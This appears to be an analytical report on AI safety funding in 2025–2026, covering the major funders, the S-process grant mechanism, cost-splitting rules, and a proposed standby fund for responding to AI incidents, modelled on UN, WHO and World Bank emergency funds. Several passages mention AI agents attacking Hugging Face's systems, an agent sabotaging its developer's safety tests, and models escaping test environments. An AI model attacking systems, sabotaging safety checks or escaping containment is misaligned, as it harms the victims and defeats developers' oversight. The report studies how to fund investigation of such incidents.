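| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1bn | Its planned giving on all catastrophic risks |
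| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | Manifund's estimate |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m | A target Longview has since removed from its website |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | An upper limit for all its causes |
| Astralis Foundation | No annual figure | $100m | A target in a job advertisement |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m | Published recommendations |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45m | The organisers' expectation for their first round |
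| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | About $15m | $40m | Private communications |

The funders in the bulletin gave about $566m in 2025, of which Coefficient gave about $409m, or 72%. The true share may differ a little because some money appears twice, for example when one funder pays through another. The $409m is also approximate because it combines two public lists that omit some grants. Coefficient itself says it committed $351m in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and building up the field.

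Coefficient's money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, through their foundation, Good Ventures. The pooled funds are much smaller. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which uses several donors' money to fill urgent gaps, gave about $15m in 2025. The Long-Term Future Fund, an older pool for small grants, gave $1.2m. In July 2026 Coefficient announced a $160m grant to an organisation called Resolution, slightly more than all the other funders in the bulletin combined gave in 2025.

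### Promises from new donors

The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, could become the second-largest funder. In June 2026 it said it was finalising more than $130m in grants for "AI resilience", which covers biological and cyber defences, the safety of AI models and AI's effects on young people. It had not published a list of these grants by 1 November.

The foundation had announced $815m of commitments across all its programmes by late September, according to figures from Inside Philanthropy that Manifund cites. It had approved agreements worth more than $750m and paid nearly $200m, just under a quarter of what it had announced. The foundation counts approved agreements towards its goal of $1bn in a year, so it could meet the goal with most of the money still unpaid.

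Anthropic has proposed a Public Benefit Fund, and employees of Anthropic and OpenAI may become large donors if stock market listings let them sell their shares. Nobody yet knows how much of this money will reach AI safety. In September the German investor Jan Beckers made a smaller but clearer commitment of €50m over three to seven years, or between €7m and €17m a year.

The bulletin's forecasts for 2026 add up to about $1.85bn, more than three times the total for 2025. That sum combines published recommendations with targets, upper limits and guesses, and it includes some giving to other causes, so it is a weak basis for a research group's hiring decisions.

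### How the S-process works

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has organised grant rounds since 2019, mostly with money from Jaan Tallinn. SFF's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) describes its method, the S-process, short for "simulation process". Evaluators, called recommenders, state how much good each additional dollar to each applicant would do. The funder then states how much it values each additional dollar that an evaluator directs, and software calculates the grants.

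Suppose an evaluator, Ana, thinks the first dollar for a laboratory would do 10 units of good, and that the value of further dollars falls steadily to zero once the laboratory has $1m. She values the first dollar for a training course at 5 units, falling to zero at $2m. If she values the first dollar at *v* and sees no use for money beyond *z*, then after a project has received *x*, its next dollar is worth

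*v* × (1 − *x*/*z*).

With $1m to allocate, Ana would give the first $500,000 to the laboratory, because each of those dollars would do more than 5 units of good there. She would divide the remaining $500,000 so that one more dollar would do the same amount of good in either place, which is 4 units. The laboratory would receive $600,000 in total and the course $400,000.

The funder reads the evaluators' notes, follows their discussions, and then draws the same kind of curve for each evaluator. If the funder's curves for Ana and a second evaluator, Ben, had the same shapes as Ana's curves for the laboratory and the course, Ana would direct $600,000 of a $1m budget and Ben $400,000.

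The software allocates the money in small increments, such as $1,000. Each increment goes to the evaluator whose next dollar the funder values most, and then to that evaluator's best remaining project. SFF also includes an imaginary evaluator whose curves are the average of the other evaluators' curves. The funder can adjust the results before making them final.

An ordinary foundation asks its donor to trust the staff with the details. In an S-process, evaluators instead "compete to convince you", according to *Considerations against s-process philanthropy*. The funder can back several people who disagree with one another without giving any of them control.

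The method favours projects that at least one evaluator is excited about over those that everyone finds acceptable, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H2-process recommendations announcement* (2021). In 2025, for example, SFF recommended $1.6m for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The three evaluators on one track recommended $1.56m of this, and the six on the main track recommended $46,000. A committee that required broad agreement would probably have given the institute much less.

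Letting a single evaluator get a project funded helps unusual ideas, but a bad project may then need to impress only one person. If each of 12 evaluators independently has a 5% chance of badly overrating a harmful project, the chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%. Other evaluators can warn the funder, but only if they have had time to look at the same project.

### Splitting the cost

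A shared round also needs a way to decide who pays for the projects that all the funders like. Lightcone Commons, a platform that Oliver Habryka announced in July 2026, adapts the S-process to do this. Funders who want the same project split its cost in proportion to their total budgets for the round.

Suppose one funder brings $30m to a round and another brings $10m, and both want to give $8m to the same project. The larger funder supplies three-quarters of their combined money, so it pays $6m and the smaller one pays $2m. If the smaller funder thinks the project should get only $4m, they split the first $4m in the same proportion, $3m and $1m. The larger funder then covers the other $4m alone, so it pays $7m in total.

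Without such a rule, an applicant could wait months while two willing donors each hope the other will go first. In a shared round, both donors state what they want by the same deadline and see how the software would split the cost, so neither can gain just by delaying.

A funder could still pretend not to want the project. If the smaller funder removed the project from its list, the larger one would have to pay the full $8m or let the grant shrink. Lightcone Commons makes this harder by giving every funder a chance to respond whenever another changes its allocation. The round ends only when all funders approve their final grants, and a funder that fails to pay within two months cannot take part again. This works much like the conditional pledge that Bagnoli and Lipman analysed, since no funder has to commit before seeing what the others will do. But the process relies on funders noticing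 when another understates its interest, which will become harder as more funders join.

The rule also gives funders a reason to bring less money. Suppose the two funders agree on $20m of projects. With budgets of $30m and $10m, the smaller funder pays $5m. If it brings $30m instead, its share rises to half and it pays $10m. So $5m of its extra $20m replaces the other funder's money, which that funder can then spend on its own next priority. A funder that dislikes that priority may prefer to keep some money outside the round, much as donors avoid a united charity that adjusts its budget around their gifts.

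### The 2026 round at the Survival and Flourishing Fund

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) expected to recommend between $14m and $28m in its main 2026 round, and named only Jaan Tallinn as a funder when it announced the round. Manifund reports that SFF recommended $63.1m for 115 grants, with $34.1m from Tallinn and $29.0m from Dustin Moskovitz. The total was large mainly because SFF had gained Moskovitz as a second funder.

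Jed McCaleb, an American technology entrepreneur, joined Tallinn in a round before Moskovitz did, although the bulletin says that no earlier round had more than one funder. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H1-process recommendations announcement* (2021) lists Tallinn and McCaleb as funders, and another round that year had three. But each of these rounds distributed less than $10m.

SFF divides its evaluators into a main track and two specialised ones. Evaluators on the "freedom" track look for ways to avoid concentrations of authority, and those on the "fairness" track look for ways to use AI to help people with little power. Any evaluator may assess any eligible application.

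| Evaluators | 2025 estimate | 2025 result | 2026 estimate | 2026 result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main track (six people) | $6m to $12m | $15.0m | $10m to $20m | $13.5m |
| Freedom track (three people) | $2m to $4m | $14.0m | $2m to $4m | $31.2m |
| Fairness track (three people) | $2m to $4m | $1.8m | $2m to $4m | $8.0m |
| Average of all evaluators | | $3.6m | | $10.4m |
| Total | $10m to $20m | $34.3m | $14m to $28m | $63.1m |

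Three people directed about half of the money in 2026 because the funders valued their recommendations so highly. This is how the S-process is supposed to work, but it makes the published budgets almost useless to applicants. It also makes the choice of evaluators very important, and SFF chooses them before the funders see any recommendations.

The evaluators had a heavy workload. One of them complained in *SFF is very suboptimal* that SFF had said the work would take 30 hours when it took far longer. Evaluators had to form an opinion on at least 50 applications, which would leave 36 minutes for each if they did nothing else in those 30 hours. The critic described buggy software and curves that did not match what evaluators really thought. In one case, an experienced evaluator's curves implied that no applicant could use more than $1.7m, and the evaluator changed some of them after a colleague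 objected. (Another participant, who may have been that evaluator, thought the limit made more sense in context.)

Ethan Ashkie, who runs the company that operates the process, replied that the evaluators had received about 200 proposals, up from about 120 in 2025, and had divided up the detailed work. He accepted that the software was not always good enough. The critic estimated that SFF's grants achieve more than half of what a better system could with the same money. That is a guess, but it suggests that the complaint is mainly about waste and delay rather than terrible grants.

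SFF published its recommendations on 30 September, more than five months after applications closed on 22 April. To reduce the delay, it lets about 40 people quickly approve "speculation grants" from individual budgets of $400,000 to $500,000. They approved more than $8m in April and May.

### Who could stop a grant

SFF's method makes it easy for one enthusiast to get a project funded, so there is a case for having someone check the risks. Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), which Ashkie runs, claims the right to refuse to handle any grant it considers harmful. In 2026 it asked nine outside organisations to review between 30 and 35 proposed grants that had divided opinion.

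SFC first told evaluators that its advisory organizations panel could approve or veto grants. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026) calls that a miscommunication and says the panel only advises. According to Manifund, Ashkie acknowledged that the process had caused delays and a backlash from some evaluators, and that SFC had declined to handle some of the grants they recommended. SFC said it did not want to work with people who advocate violence or to support work that would foreseeably inflame public debate about AI. After publishing the recommendations, SFF also withdrew one researcher's grant because it objected to his public statements.

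SFC had some good reasons for wanting to check projects. It shares responsibility for the payments it arranges, and a reckless project could harm the reputation of every other grantee. But "inflame public debate" is a vague standard, and applicants should know such rules before they spend days on an application.

The panel also has a conflict of interest. SFC invited organisations that it had worked with or recommended for funding. Only four of the nine members have agreed to be named, and three of those, the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and the Foundation for American Innovation, were among the organisations SFF recommended for grants in 2025. They were judging other groups in their own field, some of which may compete with them for money. SFC tells evaluators how many members favoured a grant, but not which ones. This confidentiality makes frank advice easier, but it also prevents evaluators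 from challenging a biased opinion.

Lightcone Commons does not let anyone block another funder's grant. It may refuse to handle a particular grant through its own payment service, but the funder can then pay the recipient directly. This avoids SFF's dispute over vetoes, but it also means that nobody can stop a harmful project if one donor insists on funding it.

### Tallinn's condition and the first Lightcone round

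When Lightcone Commons launched, Tallinn offered $10m on condition that other funders put in another $10m. Moskovitz tentatively offered about $5m, two anonymous donors at least $5m between them, and the Long-Term Future Fund and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund about $2m each. Two smaller donors offered $300,000 in total. The other funders' offers totalled about $14.3m, more than Tallinn required.

On those figures, only Moskovitz could have made the condition fail by withdrawing. Without his $5m, the others would have given $9.3m, and the round could have lost Tallinn's $10m as well. Any other single donor could have left without affecting Tallinn's pledge, so the condition gave them no extra reason to stay. It may have helped during earlier private conversations, when fewer people had made offers. If the condition had failed, Tallinn might also have spent his $10m on AI safety elsewhere, which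 would make the threat of losing it less serious.

The launch post, *Lightcone Commons*, gave an expected total of about $20m for the first round. By 1 November the organisers expected about $45m, according to Manifund. They had planned to issue recommendations around 23 October, but by 1 November they had published no results or list of grants. One recipient, the forecasting site Manifold Markets, announced that the funders had collectively awarded it $275,000.

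The platform normally adds 5% to each grant, with 3% for itself and 2% for the evaluators. On $45m that would be $2.25m, though large funders pay less. The fee gives evaluators a reason to do the work properly, but also a reason to recommend spending more. An evaluator who directs $5m earns $100,000 at the full rate. Funders can guard against this bias by reading the evaluations and comparing them with evaluations by people who earn nothing from the grants.

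Lightcone Commons should reduce paperwork for applicants because it accepts applications they have already sent to some other funders. Its evaluators may ignore projects outside their expertise. The organisers hope to hold monthly rounds, which would suit small grants, but most of the evaluators work part-time, and they missed the first round's target date for publishing recommendations.

### How much of this money was new?

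The Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF) total was more than twice the top of its estimate, but the estimate is a poor baseline. *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* shows that every round from late 2022 through 2025 exceeded its estimate. In the first half of 2023, for example, SFF expected to distribute $10m and distributed $21m.

Tallinn was the only funder in 2025, when SFF recommended $34.3m. In 2026 he supplied $34.1m and Moskovitz supplied $29.0m, so Moskovitz's contribution accounts for the entire increase. But Moskovitz was already the field's largest donor through Coefficient. If he would otherwise have given the $29.0m to AI safety through Coefficient, his contribution to the round added nothing to the field's total.

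Coefficient was planning to give much more in 2026 than in 2025, so there is no sign that it made cuts to pay for SFF's grants, though its giving might have grown even faster without those grants. Moskovitz's money can still be useful if SFF's evaluators find projects that Coefficient's staff would miss or reject.

SFF grants can also displace money from Good Ventures. If SFF gives $1m to an organisation that Good Ventures would have funded fully, it may only save Good Ventures $1m. *SFF is very suboptimal* argues that SFF's evaluators give this too little attention, and that Good Ventures is often happy for other donors to skip organisations it fully funds and support projects it won't fund. A shared list of what each funder plans to support would help evaluators avoid duplicating other funders' grants.

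SFF tries to draw in outside money with matching pledges, which made up $9.7m of its recommendations in 2025. For example, it recommended $548,000 for METR, but $428,000 of that depended on METR raising money from other donors. The software favours applicants who accept such terms because it counts the outside donations as a benefit. That is only right if those donations would not have been made anyway, and the experiments on matching give some reason to doubt that a match raises more than an unconditional lead gift would.

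All the funders that Lightcone Commons names on its website had already been involved in AI safety. The Long-Term Future Fund's contribution is not new money, because the fund was closing and needed to spend what it had left. The anonymous donors may have been new, but the website no longer mentions them. The expected total also grew by about $21m after the first offers, and nobody outside the round knows who supplied the difference. If it came from people who had never given to AI safety, Lightcone Commons would deserve a lot of credit. It could help show how much of the money was new by publishing what each funder contributed and what that funder gave to the field the year before.

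### Astralis and Humanity AI

The Astralis Foundation, based in Britain and Sweden, runs a pooled fund in the strict sense. More than a dozen donors from several countries contribute, and the foundation's staff decide how to spend the money. It supports work on AI safety in Europe and Asia and does not accept unsolicited applications.

Astralis refuses money from major AI companies and their employees, and from governments and political parties active in AI policy. This makes it harder to dismiss its grantees as speaking for the industry, which matters because Astralis is considering work on how to oversee AI companies. But the rule also excludes many of the people most likely to become large donors in the next few years. A fund for technical tests would gain less from such a ban, especially if it used the Health Effects Institute's protections.

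In its first 18 months Astralis raised more than $30m and spent it on at least 15 grantees. A job advertisement in August 2026 said it had "mobilized" over $60m that year and hoped to reach about $100m. It did not say whether "mobilized" meant pledges, money received or grants, and Astralis publishes no totals on its website. Two of its grantees, the Singapore AI Safety Hub and the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, were also among SFF's recommendations in 2025. Independent funders therefore sometimes support the same organisations, which makes those organisations less dependent on any one donor.

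According to Granted AI's *Humanity AI's First $18M*, an article for grant applicants, the foundation coalition Humanity AI announced a $500m initiative in October 2025 and had awarded its first $18m by May 2026. That is 3.6% of the announced amount. The comparison is unfair if the $500m includes grants the foundations make separately, and seven months is a short time to set up a joint programme. But the $18m is a better starting point for estimating how much money is in the pool.

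Little of the $500m seems likely to pay for technical safety research. The five priorities are democracy, education, culture, work and security. The first grantees include the AI Now Institute and the Partnership on AI, which both work on AI's effects on society, and Granted AI found no technical safety groups among the first grantees. Even SFF's totals include some money for other causes. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* classifies 86% of that year's money as AI funding.

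### Coefficient's case for separate donors

Coefficient Giving could easily set up the largest pool in the field, but it usually prefers to advise other donors on their own giving. Its argument in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) is mainly about policy work, where the source of a grant affects how people receive the results. A conservative think tank is more credible to conservatives if conservative donors support it, and a group working on European law benefits from European money. A central pool would give all such groups the same funder.

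Many of Coefficient's grantees also want Good Ventures to supply less than half of their budgets. If a group's limit is half, each $1 it raises elsewhere allows it to accept another $1 from Good Ventures. If the limit is one-third, it can accept only another $0.50, much like under the old American cap on contributions to the Global Fund. As with that cap, the outside dollar leads to additional funding only if Good Ventures wants to give more.

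Coefficient also argues that more independent donors would correct its mistakes. It admits that it was slow to recognise the growing value of technical safety research, and is glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund was already supporting that work. This experience is a good reason to have more than one decision-maker in a field where one organisation gives most of the money.

Advising donors separately does not guarantee that they decide independently. Coefficient Giving advises more than 20 individual donors, and if they all follow its recommendations, grantees will have more funders but one organisation will still make most of the judgements. Coefficient's example of a useful correction came from a fund with its own manager, which suggests that donors need independent evaluators as well as control over their own money.

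The objection to central pools is also weaker against shared rounds. A European donor can join Lightcone Commons, bring its own evaluator and fund only European groups. It keeps its name and its veto over its own money, and avoids paying the whole cost of a project that others want. A policy group may have to refuse some co-funders to protect its reputation, but the donors can find that out before the round ends. Few users of an open set of safety tests will care whether the money came from one account or several.

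Coefficient says it can usually point outside donors to grants that are two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' own marginal spending on AI safety. It gives no calculation, and part of the advantage may come from counting the money that an outside donation brings in. If $1 from a new donor brings in $1 from Good Ventures, the grantee gets $2, and the donation appears twice as effective. But Good Ventures might otherwise have spent its dollar on another safety project, in which case the donor's true advantage is smaller.

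Personal advice is probably better for a donor with unusual political ties or a preference for privacy, and Coefficient offers it to people who give at least $250,000 a year. A busy donor without a trusted adviser may do better in a shared round. Lightcone Commons estimates that choosing among unfamiliar evaluators takes about 10 hours, compared with 50 for choosing projects directly. Coefficient, the main advocate of separate giving, also refers donors to pooled funds when they want something simpler.

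## Emergency funds and the response to AI incidents

The Survival and Flourishing Fund took more than five months to turn applications into recommendations in 2026. Investigators of an AI incident need money much sooner, while engineers still remember what they did and the company still has its records. Aid and health agencies face the same problem, so they collect some of their money in advance. Their experience suggests that a fund can respond faster to a new kind of emergency when officials use their own judgement than when payments depend on fixed numerical conditions.

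| | Central Emergency Response Fund | Contingency Fund for Emergencies | Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run by | UN | World Health Organization (WHO) | World Bank |
| Who could draw on it | UN agencies | WHO | The poorest countries and approved agencies |
| What released the money | Officials' judgement, or a forecast agreed in advance | WHO's judgement | A committee's vote (cash) or fixed conditions (insurance) |
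| Speed | Work starts within 48 hours of a request, on average | Often 24 hours or less | Days after approval (cash) or at least 12 weeks into a coronavirus outbreak (insurance) |
| How donors refilled it | Yearly pledges | Gifts through the year, plus unspent money | They did not renew the insurance, and the facility closed in 2021 |

### The UN's Central Emergency Response Fund

Only UN agencies can apply to the Central Emergency Response Fund (CERF), though they can pass money on to charities. After a sudden disaster, agencies in the country send a request and UN officials decide whether to fund it. Work begins within 48 hours of the request on average, according to CERF's *Facts and Figures* (2025).

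Officials can also fund older crises that donors have neglected, as they did with $160m in October 2026. They choose these crises by analysing more than 100 indicators and consulting other aid organisations, according to allAfrica's *UN Releases $160 Million to Save Lives in 12 Underfunded Humanitarian Crises* (2026). About half of the money CERF allocated in 2025 went to neglected crises. They may well have deserved it, but CERF could not then spend it on the next earthquake. In a quiet year, the managers of an AI incident fund would be similarly tempted to pay for ordinary research. A minimum balance reserved for incidents would prevent this.

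CERF makes its fastest payments under plans that officials and agencies agree on before a disaster. Each plan specifies which forecast will trigger the payment and how the agencies will use the money. In Bangladesh in 2024, CERF released money 16 minutes after flood warnings, and aid workers reached people five days before the flood peaked. CERF's *Climate Action Account* (2026) counts 24 such plans for climate disasters in 20 countries, with $133.2m committed to them.

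The El Niño of 2015–2016 brought droughts and floods to Africa and Asia. According to CERF, an independent review of its response found that the fund was often the first to provide money, but that in most cases UN teams applied only when people were already suffering. The 48-hour average leaves out this delay because it is measured from the request. An AI incident fund that waited for the responsible company to apply could lose even more time, since the company might want to keep the incident secret.

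CERF has never reached the target of $1bn a year that the UN General Assembly endorsed in 2016. It received $576.3m for 2024 (CERF, 2025), and officials expected only about $400m for 2025, the lowest in a decade. At the pledging event in December 2025, 40 donors promised just over $300m for 2026, down from $351m a year earlier, according to CERF's *UN calls for stepped-up commitments to global emergency fund* (2025).

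By 2 October 2026, the UN's Central Emergency Response Fund (CERF) had allocated $483m for the year. Some donors give after the event. For example, the United States promised CERF part of a $2bn pledge to UN aid, as Dawn's *US pledges $2bn for UN aid work* reported. But a fund that donors refill every year is vulnerable to cuts in their aid budgets, even if emergencies are becoming more frequent.

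CERF may also attract other money. *Pooled funds catalyse funding* (2026), a brief from the Stockholm Environment Institute, describes a study that adjusted for need, conflict and other factors and found that donor governments gave more to countries after CERF had done so. The finding fits the evidence that early gifts attract later ones, but a worsening crisis will attract money from both CERF and governments, and the adjustments may not fully separate this from CERF's influence. The governments may also have taken the money from other crises. One of the brief's two authors works for CERF, but the other wrote the study.

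### WHO's small, early payments

WHO's Contingency Fund for Emergencies pays for the organisation's own work in the first days of an outbreak or other health emergency. WHO's *Contingency Fund for Emergencies (CFE)* lists several payments from May 2026. WHO released $50,000 on 2 May to investigate an unexplained respiratory illness in Cape Verde, and $500,000 on 15 May for an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. It declared the outbreak a global emergency two days later and released another $3.4m for Congo and Uganda on 19 May.

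The Cape Verde payment is a good model for AI incidents because WHO paid to find out whether the illness was dangerous. An AI incident fund could spend $50,000 on preserving records and sending an investigator before anyone knew how serious an incident was. Twenty false alarms would cost $1m, which is cheap if the fund catches one serious failure early.

Donors cannot earmark their gifts to WHO's fund, and any money left over from a response goes back into it. But in 2024 and 2025 the fund released about $2.50 for every $1 it received, a gap that reserves and returned money can cover only temporarily. It received $22m in 2024, according to WHO's *Contingency Fund for Emergencies* (2025), and released nearly $52m, according to the 2024 annual report, *Contingency fund for emergencies*. The next annual report, which has the same title, records $10.6m received and nearly $30m released in 2025.

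The fund also relies heavily on a few governments. Germany provided 39% of the $353m that donors gave between 2015 and 2025, according to WHO's *Contributions*, but only about 1% of the money received in 2025. By 18 May 2026, donors had given $5.9m for the year, and the two Ebola payments that month equalled two-thirds of that amount.

### The World Bank's pandemic insurance

The World Bank launched the Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility in 2016 because donors had been slow to pay for the response to Ebola in West Africa two years earlier. Part of the facility was a cash fund controlled by a committee on which only the donor governments, Australia, Germany and Japan, could vote. The rest was insurance, for which investors bought $320m of bonds and insurers covered another $105m. If an epidemic met certain conditions before July 2020, the money would go to the world's poorest countries.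 Otherwise the investors would get their money back and keep the interest and premiums.

The World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) sets out the conditions for a coronavirus, all of which had to hold at once:

- at least 12 weeks had passed since the outbreak began;
- there were at least 250 cases, and laboratories had confirmed more than 20% of all reported cases;
- at least 250 people had died in countries eligible for World Bank lending;
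- at least two countries had 20 or more deaths each;
- the number of cases was growing exponentially.

The insurance paid nothing for the Ebola outbreak that began in eastern Congo in 2018, because it barely spread beyond Congo. A World Bank official told Reuters journalist Strohecker that the bonds required a set number of cases or deaths in more than one country. *Designing Trigger Mechanisms for Epidemic and Pandemic Financing and Response* (Madhav, Oppenheim and Stefan, 2025) reports only four deaths in Uganda. The cash fund paid $50m for this outbreak and $11.4m for an earlier one in Congo in 2018.

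Madhav and colleagues argue that critics should have objected to the decision to insure only epidemics that spread across several countries, rather than to the trigger itself. That is fair, but the decision was a poor one for stopping an outbreak before it crossed a border. Neighbouring countries without cases also could not draw on the facility, so it could not help them prepare.

COVID-19 met all the conditions in April 2020, about five weeks after WHO called it a pandemic. The growth condition caused much of the delay. *The future of pandemic financing* (Meenan, 2020) explains that the condition required 12 weeks of data, and then two more weeks for the calculation. An outbreak that doubles every week becomes 4,096 times as large in 12 weeks. By the time the insurance paid, 59 of the poorest countries had reported cases. Countries and agencies did not receive the last of the money until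 September.

Meenan suggests that the designers may have included the growth condition to make a payout less likely and the insurance cheaper. He also points out that COVID-19 might not have met the condition if reported cases had followed a slightly different path.

The insurance paid $195.84m, the maximum for a coronavirus. This consisted of all $150m from one class of cover and $45.84m from the other, which was worth $275m but paid at most 16.67% of that for a coronavirus. The poorest countries received $88.6m more than the $107.2m donors had paid in premiums.

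But the cover had only three months left. If the pandemic had begun a year later, the donors' premiums would have produced no payout. If donors had kept the $107.2m as cash, countries would have received less in total, but the committee could have paid them in February.

The Devex opinion article *Now is not the time for the World Bank to step back* concluded that future pandemic funds should use simpler triggers and pay sooner, even if they sometimes overreact. That advice suits outbreaks, where a false alarm does little harm compared with a late response.

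### Judgement or a fixed trigger?

A fixed trigger makes it harder for politicians to delay a payment that would embarrass them. It can also encourage governments to report outbreaks early, because they know they will get help. Madhav and colleagues warn that a fund relying on judgement invites bias if the organisation that declares an emergency also receives the money. WHO's fund has this weakness, although its small payments limit the harm.

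Designers of an emergency fund need good data to choose a trigger for payouts. Madhav and colleagues recommend testing the trigger against past and simulated emergencies to see when the fund would have paid out. Forecasters can do this for floods because they have long records of rivers and rainfall, but METR's 44 documented AI incidents are far too few and too varied for such a test.

Fund designers also tend to plan for a repeat of the last emergency. After the attack on Hugging Face, they might have the fund pay out only if an AI agent breaks into another company's systems. That trigger would miss an agent that quietly sabotaged its own developer's safety tests.

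An AI incident fund should therefore rely mainly on judgement, at least for its first payments. A duty officer could approve small sums alone and explain them afterwards, while a committee approved anything larger. Gavi's $500m First Response Fund for vaccines uses a similar compromise. WHO's classification of an outbreak starts the process, but a committee makes the final decision. Madhav and colleagues worry that countries cannot easily predict which outbreaks will qualify. An AI fund could reduce this uncertainty by publishing examples of incidents it would and would not cover.

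### Who paid after the attack on Hugging Face?

After the attack by OpenAI's agents in July 2026, Hugging Face had to secure its systems, at its own expense unless OpenAI reimbursed it. OpenAI had to conduct its own inquiry and improve its safeguards, which the company would normally pay for itself. Donors paid for the outside investigation by METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems.

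METR is funded by donations, but OpenAI and other companies have also given it free access to their models. An investigator that refuses a fee is still not fully independent if the company can withhold access for its next project. METR has a policy on conflicts of interest, and the free access does not mean that it was lenient with OpenAI.

Redwood depends heavily on Coefficient Giving. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, says that Redwood runs on a $36m grant from Coefficient, whereas Manifund describes a grant of more than $70m over two years. These figures may refer to the same grant, since $36m a year for two years is $72m.

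The investigation used very little of this money. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, for a total of at most 18 days of work. At a hypothetical rate of $3,000 a day, that would cost at most $54,000, plus the time they spent preparing and writing the report. Coefficient's much larger grant had kept skilled researchers employed, so one was available when OpenAI needed an outside investigation. A standby fund that paid only for work after an incident would first have to find such people.

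Stan argues that outside scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on those companies' value. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add about $40bn a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI complete their stock market listings. Redwood already has its grant, so this concern is mainly about future growth. But a serious AI incident could push down share prices and make donors poorer just when investigators needed more money. A standby fund would avoid this problem if it held cash rather than pledges or shares in AI companies.

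OpenAI also had some influence over the investigators' mandate. It defined the incident as lasting from 7 to 13 July, and the team mostly kept to those dates (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). OpenAI could also redact the report. The investigators said it had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise (beSpacific, 2026, under the same title).

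According to The Decoder, METR wants future investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. Companies would have to promise this access when they joined a standby fund.

### Fast money that already exists

Some AI safety funders can already pay quickly. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's speculation grants now have a combined budget of about $20m, up from $4m when they began, according to Manifund. Lightcone Commons gives some people a budget for immediate grants, so a project can start before the main funders decide. It replenishes that budget from the next round's first allocations to the same projects.

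Neither budget is reserved for incidents, so the money may already have gone to other projects by the time an incident occurs. An organiser could quickly set up a standby fund by asking some of the same grantmakers to manage a separate reserve.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund has also announced a prize of $5m to $20m for starting inspections between leading AI companies. The inspectors would look for security problems before a model's release, including ways for it to escape from a test environment. Jaan Tallinn has promised at least $5m, plus another $5m if other funders give $10m, which would bring the total to $20m. The prize is meant to prevent incidents, so a standby fund would still have to pay for the response to any that occurred.

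### Reporting incidents and asking for money

A standby fund can respond only to incidents that its managers know about. The Shared AI Findings Exchange asks companies to report incidents, and its reports could alert a fund's duty officer. But a fund should not require a report from the responsible company before it pays, because the company could then block an investigation by staying silent. The fund should also accept reports from victims, employees and outside researchers.

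In August 2026, more than 100 organisations, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an open letter calling for stronger defences against AI-powered cyberattacks. They asked governments to share intelligence and provide funding, and asked leading AI developers to offer "significant funding", training, practical help and access to models, according to The Korea Times' *Top tech companies urge global response against AI cyber threats*.

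The letter specified no amounts, so it does not count as a pledge, and nobody can later check whether the signatories kept their word. It is still useful to an organiser because OpenAI and Anthropic have publicly accepted that developers should pay. An organiser could ask each company for a specific amount and a payment date.

### What a standby fund should pay for

The responsible company should pay for the damage, since it chose how to build and test its system. A standby fund should pay for work that has to be independent or that helps everyone, and for emergencies in which nobody else will pay in time.

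| Cost | Who should pay |
|---|---|
| The company's own repairs and inquiry | The company |
| The victim's repairs | The company, with an advance from the fund if the victim cannot wait |
| Access to models and the computing needed to run them | The company, in kind |
| Investigators' salaries and travel | The fund, which then charges the company a fixed fee |
| Warnings and checks at other organisations | The fund |
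| Incidents with no identifiable or solvent company | The fund |

Investigators need to be independent of the company they are examining, so they should not have to negotiate their fees with it. If the fund pays them and charges the company a fee set in advance, the company still bears the cost but cannot adjust their pay according to how favorable the report is.

Several developers may run similar agents, so a failure at one could happen at another. After an incident, an AI incident fund should therefore be able to pay for checks at other developers before their agents fail too. By contrast, the World Bank's facility could not help countries next to an outbreak until they had cases of their own.

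### Does a common fund reward carelessness?

A company may take fewer precautions if someone else will pay for the consequences. Suppose a safeguard costs $2m and reduces the chance of a $50m incident from 10% to 4%. It saves $3m on average (6% of $50m), so a company that would have to pay for all the damage buys it. If a common fund covers half the damage, the safeguard saves the company only $1.5m, so the company does better without it.

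In general, if a safeguard costs *C* and reduces the chance of an incident with damage *H* by *d*, a company that pays a share *s* of the damage gains from buying the safeguard only when

*s* × *d* × *H* > *C*.

In the example, the company has to bear more than two-thirds of the damage. This is a strong argument against using a common fund to pay for the damage, but a weak one against using it to pay for an outside investigation, which does not reduce the company's bill for the damage and may reveal something it would rather hide.

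Companies can be careless even without a fund. For example, OpenAI escapes part of the cost of its agents' behaviour if Hugging Face has to pay for its own repairs. A fund that helped victims immediately and then recovered the money from the responsible company would make carelessness more expensive. Companies would have to agree to repayment when they joined, because a fund that had to sue for every repayment would soon spend its reserve on legal fees. Some companies would refuse to join on those terms, and governments might then have to require repayment by law.

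Companies with worse records could also pay larger contributions when the fund needed refilling, but this would discourage them from reporting incidents. Suppose a reported incident adds $1m to a company's contribution, and outsiders have a 20% chance of discovering an incident that the company hides. Hiding it is cheaper on average unless the charge for a hidden incident, if discovered, is more than $5m. The fund should therefore charge much more for concealment than for the incident itself.

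## A needs assessment and funding conference for AI safety

Nobody appears to have published a proposal for a conference where funders would pledge money towards a costed list of AI safety work. The design below is therefore inferred from disaster relief, global health, research funding and software security, and it has not been tried.

Ho and colleagues proposed something fairly close in 2023, a Safety Project that would be "a site of collective contribution" to work that free riding leaves underfunded. It would publish its safety findings but let member states own or cheaply license its other inventions, so a government would lose something by staying out. This is a sensible answer to free riding, but it covers only one research project and would not show funders what the rest of the field needs.

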